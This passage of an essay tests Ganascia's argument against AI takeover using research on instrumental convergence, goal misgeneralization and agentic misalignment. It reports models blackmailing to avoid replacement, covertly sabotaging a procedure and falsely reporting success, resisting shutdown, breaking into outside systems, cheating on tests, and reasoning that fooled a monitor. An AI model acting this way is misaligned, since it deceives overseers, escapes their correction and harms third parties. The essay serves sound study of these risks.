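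But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be unclear which option gives more power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise any outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that likes two of the outcomes would rule out the third and be certain of getting one it likes, whereas boosting one of the two would give it only a 4/5 chance. An agent that likes just one outcome would boost it to 3/5, because ruling out another would give it only a 1/2 chance. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of both kinds of agent.

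Tarsney thinks the instrumental convergence thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that would help with almost any final goal. Such an agent might still hold back if seeking power were very costly or its other prospects were already good. In a world with many rivals, where nobody could hope for that much power, the thesis might predict little. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or that a takeover is likely.

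### Would a machine protect its goal?

Instrumental convergence also includes the claim that an agent will try to keep its final goal. Omohundro imagines an AI that loves books and might come to want to burn them. That change would be a disaster by the standard of its present goal, so the AI has reason to prevent it. It would have the same reason to stop its designers from correcting a badly specified goal.

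Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take a required means to it. But an agent that abandons its goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. Whether it should have kept the goal is a question about choosing ends, and instrumental convergence is supposed to depend only on choosing means.

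*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) had already set out the opposing view. An AI that maximizes paper clips and considers preserving ecosystems instead would still judge both goals by how many paper clips they would produce, so it would normally keep its goal. But switching would sometimes produce more paper clips, for example if a more powerful AI promised the first AI a huge number of them for switching and threatened to destroy every paper clip it came across otherwise.

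One commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, thinks the dispute is about words, because people worry about an AI that cares about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, whether or not we call that a goal. This seems right for the agents Bostrom describes, which judge every action, including changing their goals, by its expected results. Southan and colleagues may still be right that an agent could drop its goal without being irrational. But that wouldn't help Ganascia much, since step 1 is that machines stick to the goals people assign them. It also wouldn't undermine the car's reasoning, because the car disables its switch for the sake of a goal it still has.

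### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a charge much like Ganascia's, that the usual argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. This requires general intelligence, a greater version of what humans have. Another premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. But humans can also reflect on and revise their ends, and Müller and Cannon would expect a general superintelligence to be able to do so too.

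Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary superintelligent program that plays Go. To become dangerous, it has to think about the world outside the game and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a machine capable of these thoughts would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. The line between the two kinds of thought seems arbitrary to them.

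Häggström replies that the machine could consider such thoughts without accepting them. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the machine will correctly conclude that sparing humanity is no better in itself. He admits that this answer may fail if there are moral facts that hold regardless of an agent's goals. Even then, the machine would have to act on those facts as well as know them. Müller and Cannon discuss this possibility and say that it needs further argument. They have given a reason to think that a superintelligent machine might question a harmful goal, but no reason to think that it would give the goal up.

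Müller and Cannon, like Ganascia, accuse their opponents of moving between two senses of a word. But they and Ganascia have nearly opposite views of what would happen if a machine could reflect on its ends. Ganascia thinks the fear of a takeover depends on machines choosing their own goals, whereas Müller and Cannon think the ability to question its goals might stop a superintelligent machine from carrying out a disastrous one. They also say that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

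## Do AI systems keep to the goals people give them?

The chess robot, the coffee robot and the paper-clip maximizer are all supposed to be dangerous even though they keep the goals people gave them. Another reply to Ganascia is that people may fail to give a machine the goal they intended. This reply challenges step 1 of his argument, that machines pursue only the goals people assign to them, and is based on how engineers now build AI systems.

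Developers train a model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the numbers inside it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They do not write a goal into it directly. The assigned goal is the one that designers or users intend the system to have, and the learned goal is the one that best describes what the trained system pursues. If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, developers cannot tell from the scores which one the system has learned.

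### The agent that ran past the coin

The usual illustration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022), which describes an agent trained to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

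This was not incompetence, since the agent still dodged the enemies. Langosco and colleagues counted separately the runs in which it died or got stuck. The reward wasn't at fault either, because it was for the coin, as the designers intended. But if *J*(π) is the average reward that a strategy π earns on the training levels, then

*J*(fetch the coin) = *J*(run to the end)

so the reward could not favour one strategy over the other. Nor does the equation settle which of the two an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran more than 100 training sequences and tested the agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, because the field still had no principled account of this.

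The problem was easy to fix in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to fetch it wherever it was. The designers of a general-purpose assistant have a harder job because they don't have a list of everything they accidentally kept the same in training.

The CoinRun agent has technical autonomy because it plays without human help, but it lacks philosophical autonomy because it did not choose a rule about the coin and the wall after considering them. Ganascia's notion of heteronomy fits the agent quite well. He calls a person ruled by hunger heteronomous even though nobody else imposed the hunger. A learned goal that nobody ordered or chose can likewise govern an agent, so a machine can be heteronomous without being obedient.

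Step 1 combines two claims: that machines don't choose their goals, and that the goals they have are the ones people assigned. CoinRun is a counterexample only to the second. Ganascia could call it an engineering fault, like the faulty sensor that sends a car off its route, but the comparison is imperfect because nothing in the CoinRun agent is broken. It does what its training made it do. An agent that misses a coin threatens nobody, so the interesting question is whether anything similar happens in more capable systems.

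### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a study, *Agentic Misalignment*. The study covered 16 models, according to Willison's blog post of the same name. The researchers gave each model access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that the company was about to replace it and that the person responsible was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

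Those rates come from a scenario in which the model faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict between its goal and the company's new direction. The researchers also tested each condition alone, and either was enough to produce harmful conduct in some models. With neither, the models dealt with the email and did no harm.

The two pressures matter for different steps of Ganascia's argument. When a model blackmails someone to protect the goal in its instructions, its behavior is a case of instrumental convergence. This counts against step 2, the premise that a machine could take over only if it set its own goals. Blackmail merely to avoid replacement is harder to reconcile with step 1, since nobody had asked the model to stay in operation.

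One objection is that the scenarios were artificial. Anthropic itself called a variant in which the model could let an executive die "extremely contrived". Fortune (2026) later reported a Google DeepMind finding that sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. Companies' real prompts almost never stress this. But the same article describes experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models from shutdown, and Song, a researcher on that team, said its prompts contained no language stressing the importance of a goal.

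Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) have since identified a likely cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. The safety training of the Claude 4 models was almost entirely chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act. The models seem to have treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and drawn on what they had read about AI, much of it probably science fiction. In a related test, a model misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

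Ganascia dismisses the creature that turns on its creator as an ancient myth. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the models learned to act like that creature from modern versions of the myth. This gives Ganascia a decent defence of half of step 1, because a machine that imitates a character has not chosen its own ends. It doesn't help with the other half, because no one at Anthropic gave Claude the role of a blackmailer.

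As with CoinRun, attempts to fix the problem showed that a good test score can be poor evidence of what a system has learned. Training a model on thousands of scenarios much like the test, with examples of the AI behaving well, cut its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the values behind the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone on the test, but it misbehaved considerably more often than later models in situations far from its training.

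### Sabotage in the 2026 follow-up

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two failures: harmful compliance, in which the model does something bad that the user asked for, and agentic misalignment, in which it pursues a motivation of its own against the user's instructions. If that description is accurate, agentic misalignment directly contradicts step 1.

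Their clearest case is a simulated AI laboratory that planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the project's research agent, which had already objected to the plan. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11. In one run it made the procedure ineffective, reported that everything had gone well, and admitted what it had done only when the project's leader asked pointed questions. Eleven other models together interfered secretly only once in 220 runs, though many openly overrode the team.

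Some of this is easy to explain without assuming that the machine has a will of its own. The scenario gave Gemini a past that included the objection, so Gemini may have been continuing a role. In 12 of the 20 runs, it also remarked that the situation might be a test. Lynch and colleagues add that they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and that their rates are not a ranking of models. Still, the instructions were to run the procedure, and users can't rely on step 1 if they can't predict when a model will take up some other role.

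They also mention an incident outside the laboratory. After a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The attack was nasty, but the agent was still trying to get its code accepted. Neither this agent nor Gemini came close to having power over people in general.

### Shutdown before the task is finished

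Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI, asked 13 models to solve maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's instructions told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%.

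Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a different result for Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The two accounts may describe different versions of the experiment, since Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and where it appeared. Palisade thought neither a survival instinct nor ambiguous instructions could fully explain the resistance.

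Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that ambiguity explains most of this behavior. The researchers built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to submit its answers early.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
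| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only once the task is complete | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked every time on o3 and o4-mini. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, it had written in its reasoning that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. It also often wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The researchers concluded that the experiment shows a risk of accidents rather than a model with its own agenda, though they did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

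This is good news for step 1, but it makes step 2 less plausible. If the models resisted because they were trying to finish the maths, they are a small-scale version of Russell's coffee robot. The final row of the table also fits LeCun's remark that such a robot would have no reason to survive once the coffee had arrived. One commenter under the post similarly argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its work is already reasoning as theorists of instrumental convergence predicted, and that clear instructions merely outweigh this reasoning. One reply distinguished this narrow reasoning about a particular task from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and found no evidence of the general tendency here.

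Both could be right. The narrow kind shows that a machine can resist people without choosing a new goal, and the absence of the general kind suggests that good instructions will often solve the problem. In any case, resisting shutdown while working on maths problems is very different from a takeover. Thorstad points out that the models would have done no harm by staying on, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the difficulty came from a single model.

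### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026 Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. Anthropic examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Each began as an exercise in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected to the internet.

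In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public Python software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all apparently belonging to security firms that check new packages. The model used one firm's credentials to enter that firm's live database. Along the way, it looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed to register an email address, though nobody had told it to get money. Getting money was an instrumental goal, like the chess robot's full battery, but the model pursued it in the real world.

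In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it doubted that explanation. Mythos 5 noted signs of the real internet in only 1% of its steps, but separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged 79% of it to be real. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model committed to the upload, adding stronger hints that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by that route only when told outright that the target was on the public internet.

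The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when reminded to leave other systems alone, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no coordination, no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the assigned task.

A supporter of Ganascia can cite that last finding, because people built the exercise, wrote the instructions, connected the machine to the internet by mistake and failed to specify which systems were off limits. On this reading, step 1 still holds, and the incidents were accidents involving an automaton, like the Uber crash.

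Whether step 1 holds depends on what counts as the assigned goal. If it is the literal task, retrieving the secret, the models kept to it. But the designers wanted the secret retrieved without an attack on strangers, and Mythos 5 behaved as if the secret mattered far more than the strangers did. On the literal reading step 1 holds, but it is much less reassuring, because a machine can then keep to its goal and still do things its makers would have forbidden.

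None of the models tried to gain lasting control of anything. Another Claude model, used only for research inside Anthropic, broke into neighbouring systems but stopped when it recognised a real company's name. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point, so this may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run with permission to abandon a broken exercise, the model always gave up soon after its original target disappeared, which a machine seeking power would not do. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs of a simulated version, against roughly 80% for Mythos 5. More worryingly, a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real.

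### Reasoning about training

Training can also produce goals that concern the training itself. OpenAI describes models that reason at length, and sometimes wrongly, about what a test is for and which answer will earn a reward. In some cases, a model recognises a safety test but concludes that it rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports on tests in which the security firm Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to get the right answers. Irregular warned that training which rewards such answers could teach a model to break rules.

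Training a model to misbehave in one way can also make it misbehave in others. Anthropic found that when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Anthropic suggests that the model had inferred what sort of character cheats and had taken on that character's other traits. The researchers produced this behavior by rewarding cheating, and the stated desire does not show that the model had a plan, let alone the means to carry one out, even though a machine that talks of ruling the world sounds like what Ganascia says nobody knows how to build.

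Højmark and Newman work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), they report that the model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its present conduct would shape later models. For example, it considered that a bad action might earn a reward and so become more common. Sometimes it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be.

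Of all these cases, this one looks most like philosophical autonomy as Ganascia describes it, because he draws on Rousseau and Kant for the idea of adopting a rule for one's future conduct. A more mundane explanation, and Højmark and Newman's best guess, is that the habit grew out of reasoning about rewards during training. The goals that GLM-5.3 protected were also apparently ones it thought its developers wanted, so a defender of step 1 could call the model unusually loyal. But Højmark and Newman raise the possibility that a model with a bad learned goal could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, keep the goal and act on it later. They do not report that GLM-5.3 did this.

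Researchers are only beginning to measure how such traits arise. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a given trait more common. Developers who could do this reliably would have a much better basis for saying that a model has learned the goal they assigned.
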